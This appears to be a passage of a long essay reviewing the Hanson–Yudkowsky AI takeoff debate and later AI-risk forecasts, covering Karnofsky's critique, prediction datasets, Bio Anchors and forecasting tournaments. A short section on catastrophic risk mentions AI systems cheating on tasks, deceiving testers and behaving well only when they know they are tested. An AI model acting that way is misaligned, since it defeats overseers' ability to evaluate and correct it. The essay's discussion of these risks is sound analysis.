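In this debate, "architecture" meant the basic design of a mind, and "content" meant everything it has learned, including what earlier generations worked out. Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could skip much of what people had learned. In 2017 he cited DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as a striking example. The program learned Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became better than any person within days. Hanson answered that this was very weak evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to do such things without much content.

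Most of the evidence since then points the other way. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a game with hidden information and far more possible moves, needed human games to start its training. The most general systems are language models, which could not exist without their training data, a large part of everything people have written.

Hanson was wrong about the design, however. Davis found two of Hanson's predictions from the time of the debate. In one, Hanson expected AIs to be able to use Cyc's store of facts well before they could use ordinary writing. In the other, he called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence. Language models can use ordinary writing very well without Cyc, and they come from a method much closer to the one he dismissed.

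Yudkowsky later said that events had gone even further in his direction than he had argued, because GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a simpler design and wider abilities than he had expected. He recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a special part of the brain for it. 1a3orn searched the book for "car" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky did say in the book that a human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but not that its design would be simple.

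### One team or many?

Yudkowsky expected AI projects to have such different designs that they could hardly share improvements, so whoever got ahead would stay ahead. Hanson thought designs would converge, as they had for cars and other inventions, and that sharing would then become easy. Most leading systems now use variants of one design, the transformer, and a good improvement to it can spread across the industry.

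1a3orn also sided with Hanson on whether AIs could exchange what they had learned, but other readers disagreed. One thought companies mostly train new systems from scratch and discard the old ones, which would be surprising if Hanson were right. Another pointed out that merging two networks usually works only if they started from the same point and shared the early part of their training.

Team size is a simpler test of the early claims. In his comments, Christiano wrote that AI projects had become "billion-dollar affairs", and that nine people taking over the world looked even less plausible than it had in 2008. People were now arguing about whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion, which he thought was a different question.

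Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that small teams were still making the big advances. He thought OpenAI had employed perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2 in 2019, and 60 when it released GPT-3. Christiano replied that neither program had come anywhere near taking over the world, and that projects were growing quickly. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names in the credits for GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, though he still expected small groups to stay fairly close behind.

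Habryka's other objection, that an AI could destroy the world without owning most of its wealth, is harder to dismiss. If an AI could make a cheap weapon that killed nearly everyone, it could do so from inside a company of any size. Christiano's figures are good evidence about who will build powerful AI, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous it will be.

In late 2026 the strongest systems still come from a few large companies, and none has gained a permanent lead. That is much closer to what Hanson described than to a "brain in a box in a basement". But we can't infer from this what will happen if one company's AI becomes able to do all the work of designing its successor.

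### Has the takeoff started?

Yudkowsky defined a foom as a jump over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". So far, AI has passed human ability in one task after another over years, and most of the improvement has come from people building larger systems. In 2021 he wrote that this had surprised him, and that he could now imagine AI reaching human level and somewhat beyond without redesigning itself, then staying there for a while before any foom.

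AI companies do now use their models to write much of the code, and to do some of the research, for the next ones. This is a feedback loop of the kind both men expected, but having a loop is not enough for a foom. Suppose an AI takes over some share of the research and does it instantly, while people do the rest no faster than before. The whole job then goes faster by:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share the AI does)

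If the AI does a quarter of the work, research speeds up by only a third. At 90 per cent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Progress could therefore look fairly ordinary until the AI took over the last few tasks, and then change very quickly. It could also stay slow if some of those tasks were experiments that need scarce chips. A company's report of how much work its AI does is useful, but we can't tell from it alone whether each improvement will produce another at least as large. Nobody has yet shown publicly that this happens.

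Hanson's version hasn't come true either. He expected the world economy's doubling time to fall to about a month once machines could do most human work, and it is still many years. Machines can't yet do this, so neither man's forecast for this stage has failed.

### Hanson's other misses

By 2011 Hanson had qualified his praise of Cyc, allowing that it might not have enough content yet, or might have the wrong content or format. Yudkowsky had seen the problem in 2008, when he proposed replacing all of Cyc's English words with random symbols to see what it could still do. He thought Cyc would turn out to contain a little knowledge of simple mathematics and none of the real world.

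Hanson's prediction favoring copied brains has held up no better, although both he and Yudkowsky were very unsure about dates. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander thought this made Hanson's whole position less relevant than it had been in 2008. By then, Christiano had become the main defender of gradual progress, and his case did not rely on copied brains.

Hanson's worst miss was probably his later estimate of when AI would arrive. He asked researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human ability over the previous twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up. If a field has covered 5 per cent of the distance in twenty years and keeps to that pace, the whole journey takes:

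20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years

Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfields had covered in the past 20 years. Melanie Mitchell, who studies how machines make analogies, answered 5 per cent. Murray Shanahan answered 10 per cent for knowledge representation, a rate at which the whole distance would take 200 years. Christiano called the resulting forecast of about 300 years "particularly crazy".

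He tested it in 2022 on the kind of puzzle Mitchell had worked with, in which a program is shown how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. One of OpenAI's language models solved nine out of ten. That is a small test, and such puzzles cover only part of what people mean by analogy. But a field with 95 per cent of the distance still to go shouldn't have come that far within a few years.

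Hanson used an outside view that seemed careful, since he asked experts about past progress rather than their hopes. It failed because he assumed a steady pace and because the progress came from outside the experts' own research. People who had spent twenty years working on analogy programs had little reason to expect that a system trained to predict text would solve their puzzles.

### The Olympiad forecasts

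Christiano and Yudkowsky did manage to make one testable forecast, on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school mathematicians, by 2025. In February 2022, after they had discussed it, Christiano recorded his own probability as less than 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's as more than 16 per cent.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that their systems had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's account of the conditions, which were two 4.5-hour sessions with no internet or other tools. Yudkowsky won, at least in spirit, but some traders in a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, still argued about the terms. The forecast required the AI to have been built before the contest, which was hard for outsiders to check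 for an unreleased system.

Yudkowsky didn't win by much, because both he and Christiano had thought the result unlikely. If their forecasts were exactly 16 and 8 per cent, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. An observer who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky's judgement on such questions by 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Christiano had said in advance that he would give Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which is also a 2 to 1 shift.

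Christiano had also written that an AI gold medal might move his own estimate of a hard takeoff from 30 per cent to 50. That change would be justified if the medal were about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that isn't, which seems too high. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. With slightly different problems, the same systems might have missed gold, or won it without having improved. The medal shows that Christiano expected too little from AI in mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about whether there will be a hard takeoff.

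### Will misaligned AI be catastrophic?

None of these results settles the most important claim, Yudkowsky's warning about AI. The warning is about an AI much more capable than people, so nearly everyone on both sides would have expected humanity to survive until 2026. Its survival therefore hardly favours either view.

AI systems so far give mixed evidence. Language models are good at working out what people mean, which some early readers of Yudkowsky expected to be the hard part. But he had concluded by 2002 that a machine could understand what people want without caring about it. Researchers have since caught AI systems cheating on tasks and deceiving their testers. These failures show that training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers want, but they don't show that a more capable system would kill anyone.

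The speed of takeoff should make some difference. Garfinkel argued that the early case for disaster relied on a sudden jump, so anyone who now expects gradual progress has lost one of the main reasons to accept it. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that it hardly matters whether AI takes a week or four years to go far beyond human ability. Four years would give developers many more chances to find and fix mistakes, but to use them, developers would have to be able to tell an AI that shares their goals from one that behaves well because it knows they are testing it.

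## How did the dispute change the way AI risk estimates are made and judged?

In August 2010 Alexander Kruel, a German member of LessWrong, asked in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* how supporters of the Singularity Institute (then abbreviated SIAI) had worked out that it deserved their money. He could follow many of the Institute's arguments but could not tell whether they had a solid basis. Its estimates seemed to depend on one another, and he likened the result to a castle in the air. He had found no peer review or outside inspection. He also wondered why Vinge, Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were not more alarmed.

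Yudkowsky, who was busy preparing for a conference, replied with a reading list and asked other readers to find the links. The list included his debate with Hanson, Drexler's textbook on nanotechnology and his own essays on quantum mechanics. When Kruel said he could not judge the probabilities, Yudkowsky asked if Kruel had better data, since "Suspending judgment is not a realistic policy." He thought scientists would not review such long arguments because they would gain no prestige from doing so.

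Kruel answered that he already knew the arguments and donated. He wanted the formulas, the variables and the sources behind them, in a form that an outsider could check. If someone told him that a particle collider had a 75 per cent chance of destroying the world, he would ask where that figure came from. One reader said Kruel just wanted a brochure. But Yudkowsky's reply contained no calculation, and a reader can't check a probability by reading a million words of surrounding argument.

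Another commenter gave an example of self-improvement that was easier to test, because anyone with a computer could examine it. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can also optimise its own code. It can then use the time it saves to optimise a little more, but the gains soon run out. The commenter called this weak evidence, and a reply pointed out that a compiler can only improve a program so much because it has to leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

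That October Goertzel, who had served as the Institute's director of research, published an essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The idea was that anyone who built an advanced AI without a proof of its Friendliness would very probably end the human race. Goertzel had asked for a written argument and never received one that satisfied him, so he reconstructed it himself:

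- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with a rough copy of them could still go badly wrong.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could not stop it.
- A hard takeoff that starts from an AI without provable Friendliness will therefore probably be fatal.

Goertzel objected that nobody proposes to pick a mind at random. He expected people to learn how to make AI ethical by experimenting with early systems. This is a fair criticism of the first step, but it doesn't show how close a careful designer would get, and Goertzel had no estimate of that either.

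### A charity evaluator asks for evidence

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had also been looking at the Institute. In June 2010 it said that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject (GiveWell, 2010). But it did not think giving to the Institute was a good way to help.

Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, continued his questions in a May 2011 phone call to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute. They edited the transcript together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky asked which of the Institute's papers or tools would help make AI safe. Tallinn thought its main contribution was to have pointed out the problem. Karnofsky said that designing AI safety tools so early was like designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits,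 and said this made him feel like a patient looking for a cure, who can't wait for a better time to start.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would probably not apply to what actually happened.

A year later, Karnofsky explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Kruel and Amodei were among those who commented on his draft, so there is a documented link between the complaints of 2010 and this critique. Karnofsky had three main objections.

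He first supposed that the Institute had built an AI and that a hundred brilliant people had checked the proof of its Friendliness. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure. His best comparison was cryptography, where researchers prove that a system is secure and later find that the proof, or its definition of "secure", was wrong.

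He also thought the Institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. An agent and a tool both calculate which action would best achieve some goal, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays the result and lets a person decide. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

Finally, Karnofsky thought the Institute's scenario was more specific, and needed more things to be true together, than it first seemed. He put the chance that "Friendliness" would turn out to be irrelevant or nonsensical above 90 per cent. This was the old charge of too many details, and here it seems justified, because when people know very little about a future technology, any one theory about it will probably be wrong. But that also means his confidence applied to the Institute's theory, and much less to whether AI would be dangerous.

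Karnofsky's tool objection has held up least well. In 2011 Tallinn had already told him that someone could turn a tool into an agent by connecting a simple "master" program, which would keep querying the tool for the best action and then perform it. AI companies now make agents in much this way, by running a language model in a loop and giving it access to other software. Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that people can check a route on a map because they understand roads, but may not be able to check a plan from a machine much cleverer than they are. He added that judging whether a tool was safe would take experts in AI safety. But Karnofsky was right that the Institute had not made these arguments clearly in public before he raised the objection.

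Karnofsky also accused the Institute's staff and supporters of believing, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he didn't think they showed that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, just as sensible essays about what makes a good basketball player wouldn't show that their author could play. As evidence, he wanted achievements that outsiders would recognise, such as a successful business, a major award or a clear innovation. He thought the belief did harm because it let the Institute blame its critics' reasoning instead of improving its own arguments.

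### What came of the critique

Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute, had read a draft. He said that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Under Karnofsky's post, he listed what had changed since September 2011. The Institute now had a strategic plan, a working donor database and regular checks on its bank accounts, from which someone had earlier stolen about $118,000. He expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. When a commenter claimed that the improvements would have been impossible without more funding, Muehlhauser disagreed and admitted that the Institute, which taught rationality, had been held back on many of them by "a gap in general rationality" rather than by a lack of money.

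Most of these changes came before the critique, so it can't have caused them. Karnofsky's questions in 2011 could plausibly have encouraged them.

In September 2016 Karnofsky published "Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About", and one of the three was the risk from advanced AI. By then he was directing grants for Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell. That year it gave $500,000 to MIRI (the renamed Institute), while stating strong reservations about its research. Karnofsky could have come to believe that AI risk was important and still thought that the Institute had argued for it badly, so his change of mind does not show that his 2012 objections were wrong.

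Open Philanthropy then paid for the kind of analysis that Kruel had wanted. Two examples are Carlsmith's estimate, which gives a probability for each of six steps, and Ajeya Cotra's 169-page forecast of when AI would arrive. A sceptic can change a number in either report and see how the answer changes. The reports are linked to the earlier dispute through its best-known outside critic, who went on to direct the funding. There is less evidence that they took this form because of the dispute. AI was improving quickly, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the subject to a wider audience, and any large funder would have wanted reasons in writing.

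### 257 old predictions

Two Singularity Institute researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, also searched the literature since 1950 and compiled a dataset of 257 predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute analysed the 95 that said when human-level AI would arrive.

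Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat the same task and soon learn whether they were right, and AI forecasters can do neither. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind from insight. People can roughly predict how long it will take to finish a video game, because most of the work is familiar, but not when someone will prove a famous mathematical conjecture. Many forecasters had treated AI as pure grind by assuming it would arrive once computers were fast enough, but they hadn't shown that it needed no new ideas.

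To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a forecaster gave a year with even odds, he used that year. If they gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020 would become 2012. This makes the dates easy to compare but discards the width of each range, so the results cannot show whether the ranges were too narrow.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, which is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but far enough away that the forecaster won't soon look foolish. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Forecasters may have chosen dates for these reasons, but that motive is a guess, and most of the predictions fell outside the range.

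Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, Kevin Kelly's name for the claim that people predict AI for about the time they expect to die, just soon enough to save them. Kelly named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. They could estimate a life expectancy for 55 of the forecasters, and only 12 of those had predicted a date within five years of it. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of each person's expected death, about ten would have fallen that close by chance. The test gives the law almost no support, but it does not address the looser claim that people tend to expect AI within their own lifetimes.

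The paper's most famous result was that experts had done no better than anyone else. The 16–25 year range contained 34 per cent of experts' predictions and 39 per cent of other people's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that this comparison rested on a misread column in the spreadsheet. The column recorded how a forecaster had justified a date, with "expert authority" as one option, rather than who was an expert, so an AI researcher who used a model would have counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake, but a later paper by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had already repeated the result.

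AI Impacts corrected the data and sorted the forecasters by occupation. Researchers who worked on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. People who published predictions also expected it sooner than similar people who answered surveys, perhaps because people who think AI is close have more reason to write about it. If so, any collection of published forecasts will lean towards early dates. The forecaster's age had almost no correlation with the predicted wait. This also counts against the Maes-Garreau law, because older people should have predicted shorter waits if they were hoping AI would arrive in time to save them.

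The mistake came to light because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. Yudkowsky had published no such data for his early forecasts.

The 2014 paper gives another reason to be careful about judging forecasters by their credentials. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, were leading experts with a definite research plan, but they were far too optimistic. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who annoyed the whole field, correctly predicted many of its difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that any reasonable observer at the time would have trusted the organisers over Dreyfus.

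They also tested Hanson's growth eras, a test explicitly linked to the 2008 debate. They asked whether the pattern would have survived small changes to history. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, for example, industry might have come much later. A law that depends on where coal was located is a weak guide to the date of the next era. Moore's law did better because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe.

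### Yudkowsky attacks forecasts from biology

Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match a brain, how much computation training it would take, and when somebody could afford that. According to *Biological Anchors*, a summary on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the report gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. The forecast had a full range and a published method, much as critics of the early predictions had wanted.

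Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that comparing computers with brains is a hopeless way to predict when AI will arrive. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations, beginning with Hans Moravec in 1988. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but have no graph of the other two. He compared the method to predicting that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts because a brain runs on about 20 watts, a prediction nobody would make.

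Yudkowsky also argued that an estimate of the computation AI will need is usually too high if it is based on the best method known today, because people keep finding more efficient ones. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that the computation needed would halve every two or three years. Yudkowsky replied that, at that rate, AI methods would have become only about fifty times more efficient in the fifteen years to 2021. Researchers with the methods of 2006 and fifty times the computing power should then have been able to match anything AI could do in 2021, which he found absurd.

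The link to the earlier dispute is documented in this case, because *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* refers to both Yudkowsky's failed 1999 forecast and his chapter on biases. He added to that chapter's lesson about narrow ranges, warning that widening a range doesn't help much if its centre comes from a bad method.

The sharpest replies came from people who also took AI risk seriously. In the comments, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so computing power was the biggest source of change and deserved most of a forecaster's attention. Christiano compared old and new chess programs. Someone with modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, and someone with modern hardware and the old software could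 have won on less than a thousandth. But no practical amount of hardware would bring the old software up to the standard of 2015. Hardware therefore looks more important for repeating an old achievement cheaply, and software for reaching a new one.

Christiano also thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to Moravec. In Yudkowsky's essay, Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. But in the passage Christiano quoted, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast of large effects between 2010 and 2030. If he is right, Yudkowsky treated a forecast about hardware as one about AI, much as some of Yudkowsky's critics treat his 1999 target as a forecast.

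Later events have supported Yudkowsky's conclusion more than his reasons. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that Cotra had been right about the most important thing, that AI would improve as companies trained larger systems. But a date in the 2050s for transformative AI no longer seemed plausible, and most current estimates ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Yudkowsky had predicted the direction of her error, but he had offered no comparable forecast of his own apart from a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030. If transformative AI arrives by 2031, Cotra's forecast of 10 per cent will receive a penalty of 3.3 on the logarithmic score, compared with 1 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

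### Paying people to persuade each other

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, tried to find out whether forecasters who disagreed about human extinction could bring their estimates closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and saw the other side's arguments. The organisers paid them for accuracy and for writing persuasive explanations. The Institute published these medians in 2023:

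| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% (all experts) |

Months of discussion hardly moved either group. A smaller project followed, with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.12 per cent. But over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at about 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at about 40 per cent. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about how soon AI would become powerful.

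Hanson and Yudkowsky failed to agree in 2008 even though both knew Aumann's theorem, and the tournament shows that their stubbornness was not the only reason. It is plausible but not established that their dispute influenced the tournament. Open Philanthropy helped fund the Forecasting Research Institute, but Tetlock had been running forecasting contests about politics since the 1980s.

The tournament also included short-term questions, such as whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. An AI did win gold, so their penalties are 5.4 and 3.5. Yudkowsky's 16 per cent would receive 2.6. Both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. A follow-up in 2025 found no clear relation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about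 the long-term risk of extinction.

The same problem appears in newer work. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, that its panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for general AI, provided it came before 2100, and that the superforecasters gave 2047. The definition was demanding, since the AI had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job. In another report that year, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Institute said recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to move the experts' dates earlier, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI will be dangerous when it comes.

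The AI Futures Project, a small group led by Kokotajlo, has gone further in checking its own work. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over much of AI research within about two years. Early in 2026 it compared the story with events and found that the things it could measure had moved at about two-thirds of the predicted speed. At that pace, a change predicted to take two years would take three.

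Forecasters may grade themselves generously. When Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to check Kurzweil's predictions, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Still, the AI Futures Project published measurable claims in advance, so other people can repeat the grading. Kokotajlo had taken part in the arguments over Yudkowsky's record and his attack on Cotra, and this plausibly made him keener to check forecasts against results.

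### Are the numbers good enough to guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in July 2024 that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. They considered three ways to make such an estimate. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out a species like ours. The second is to calculate the probability from known laws, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes using the laws of physics, but nobody has comparable laws for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they thought was little more than putting a number on a feeling.

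Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions would carry over to extinction risk. A person can be excellent at forecasting elections, where most of the probabilities lie between 5 and 95 per cent, without being able to tell a risk of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. Nobody could learn that skill from feedback about extinctions. And they thought that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do.

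The philosopher David Thorstad made a related complaint in his paper "Against the Singularity Hypothesis". He argued that a claim as striking as an intelligence explosion needs very strong evidence, and that its supporters have not provided it. Like Hanson in 1998, he expected improvements to become harder to find. In December 2025 he began a blog series on how people in the effective altruism movement form and defend their beliefs.

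Defenders of the estimates can accept much of this. Kruel would have agreed that a probability without visible reasons deserves little trust. But people who refuse to give a number still have to decide what to do about AI. A government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were small enough to ignore, and that judgement is no better supported than the estimates. Demanding strong evidence also leaves open what to assume until the evidence arrives.

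People can also sometimes choose a policy without an accurate risk estimate. Suppose a safety rule would remove one-hundredth of the risk that AI kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The rule would save about 170,000 lives on average if the risk is 2.13 per cent, as the superforecasters estimated, and about 960,000 if it is 12 per cent, as the AI experts estimated. If the rule is cheap, both groups can support it without settling their disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor also favoured policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low.

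Their objection is stronger against an expensive policy, such as stopping AI research for decades. The tournament can't rule out that the true risk is a thousand times lower than the superforecasters believed, in which case the same rule would save about 170 lives. The calculation also assumes that the rule would remove a hundredth of the risk, but forecasters have even less evidence about a particular rule's effect than about the risk itself.
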